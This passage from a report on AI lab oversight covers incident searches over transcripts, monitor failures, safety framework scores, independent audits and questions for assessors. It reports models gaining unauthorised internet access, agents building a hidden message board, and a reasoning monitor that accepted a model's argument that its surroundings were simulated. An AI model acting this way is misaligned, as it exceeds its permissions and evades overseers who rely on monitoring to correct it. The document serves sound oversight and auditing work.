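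Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding four known incidents is reassuring but weak evidence that a search misses very little. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Reading a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would not help much. If a sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or hundreds of thousands of incidents. A better check would be to plant altered copies of the known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds, although this would reveal little about how well it finds unfamiliar kinds of incident.

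People can also find the right record and misread it. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After later rerunning the models with altered evidence, Anthropic decided that their reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the surroundings were simulated, and that it should have relied less on Claude's stated beliefs. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, one type that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

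### What outsiders can see

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure was quick, but outsiders know about it, and about the failures it uncovered, only because Anthropic published them. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, point out that disclosure determines which incidents enter the public record. A laboratory that searches hard and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. For example, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights the company's disclosure of a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests). The gap counts against Anthropic's monitoring, but a competitor's silence about such gaps is not evidence that it monitors well.

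Outsiders can also read the companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%.

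The governance scores are the most relevant to warnings. They cover who makes decisions, who audits them, and risk culture, including whether staff can speak up. The median was 20%, although a company that combined the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Most companies also scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which would have included a message board that agents had built for themselves.

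These scores are for documents, and Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not reflect practice. They also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company can score well on speaking up by promising not to punish anyone who does, but this doesn't show whether an engineer would wake a vice president at two in the morning. The scores also predate the incidents of 2026 and the rules companies introduced after them.

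Former employees can say more about daily practice. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Drawing on his own conversations, Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic works harder at its culture, but that even its staff seem to underestimate the problems. Both accounts are useful leads, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff.

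*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine how companies make safety decisions as well as how their models behave. Auditors would see governance records and interview staff, repeat their reviews after serious incidents, and withdraw conclusions that had gone out of date. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second relies less on companies' own statements, and the leading companies should aim for it soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. An injected-warning test would fit the second level well because it produces evidence not written by the company.

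METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the system meant to raise the alarm.

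Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company and an informed outsider can thus see much the same evidence and disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed. People who read only Anthropic's conclusion would not have known about this disagreement.

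On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR much wider access than Jurkovic and colleagues had. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at the company and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and Reuters notes that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

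METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. These may be more useful than many more transcripts for judging how a company handles warnings. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach did not cover staff decisions, so it could not explain why people who had found the message board let the test continue.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor with limited time should ask for evidence that would be hard to produce for the occasion:

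- Alerts that staff dismissed in the past year and that later proved correct, with the reasons they gave at the time.
- The history of 20 serious warnings that the assessor picks at random, from the first sighting to the decision, including any that nobody answered.
- The last few times a junior employee stopped work, including mistaken stops, and what has happened to those employees since.
- Stage-by-stage results of an unannounced test, with the number of warnings and of unnecessary stops.
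- A list of the records that nobody reviews, drawn up by someone who doesn't run the monitoring.
- Private interviews with front-line staff whom the assessor chooses.
- The name and number of the person who can stop the organisation's riskiest activity tonight. The assessor should ring it.
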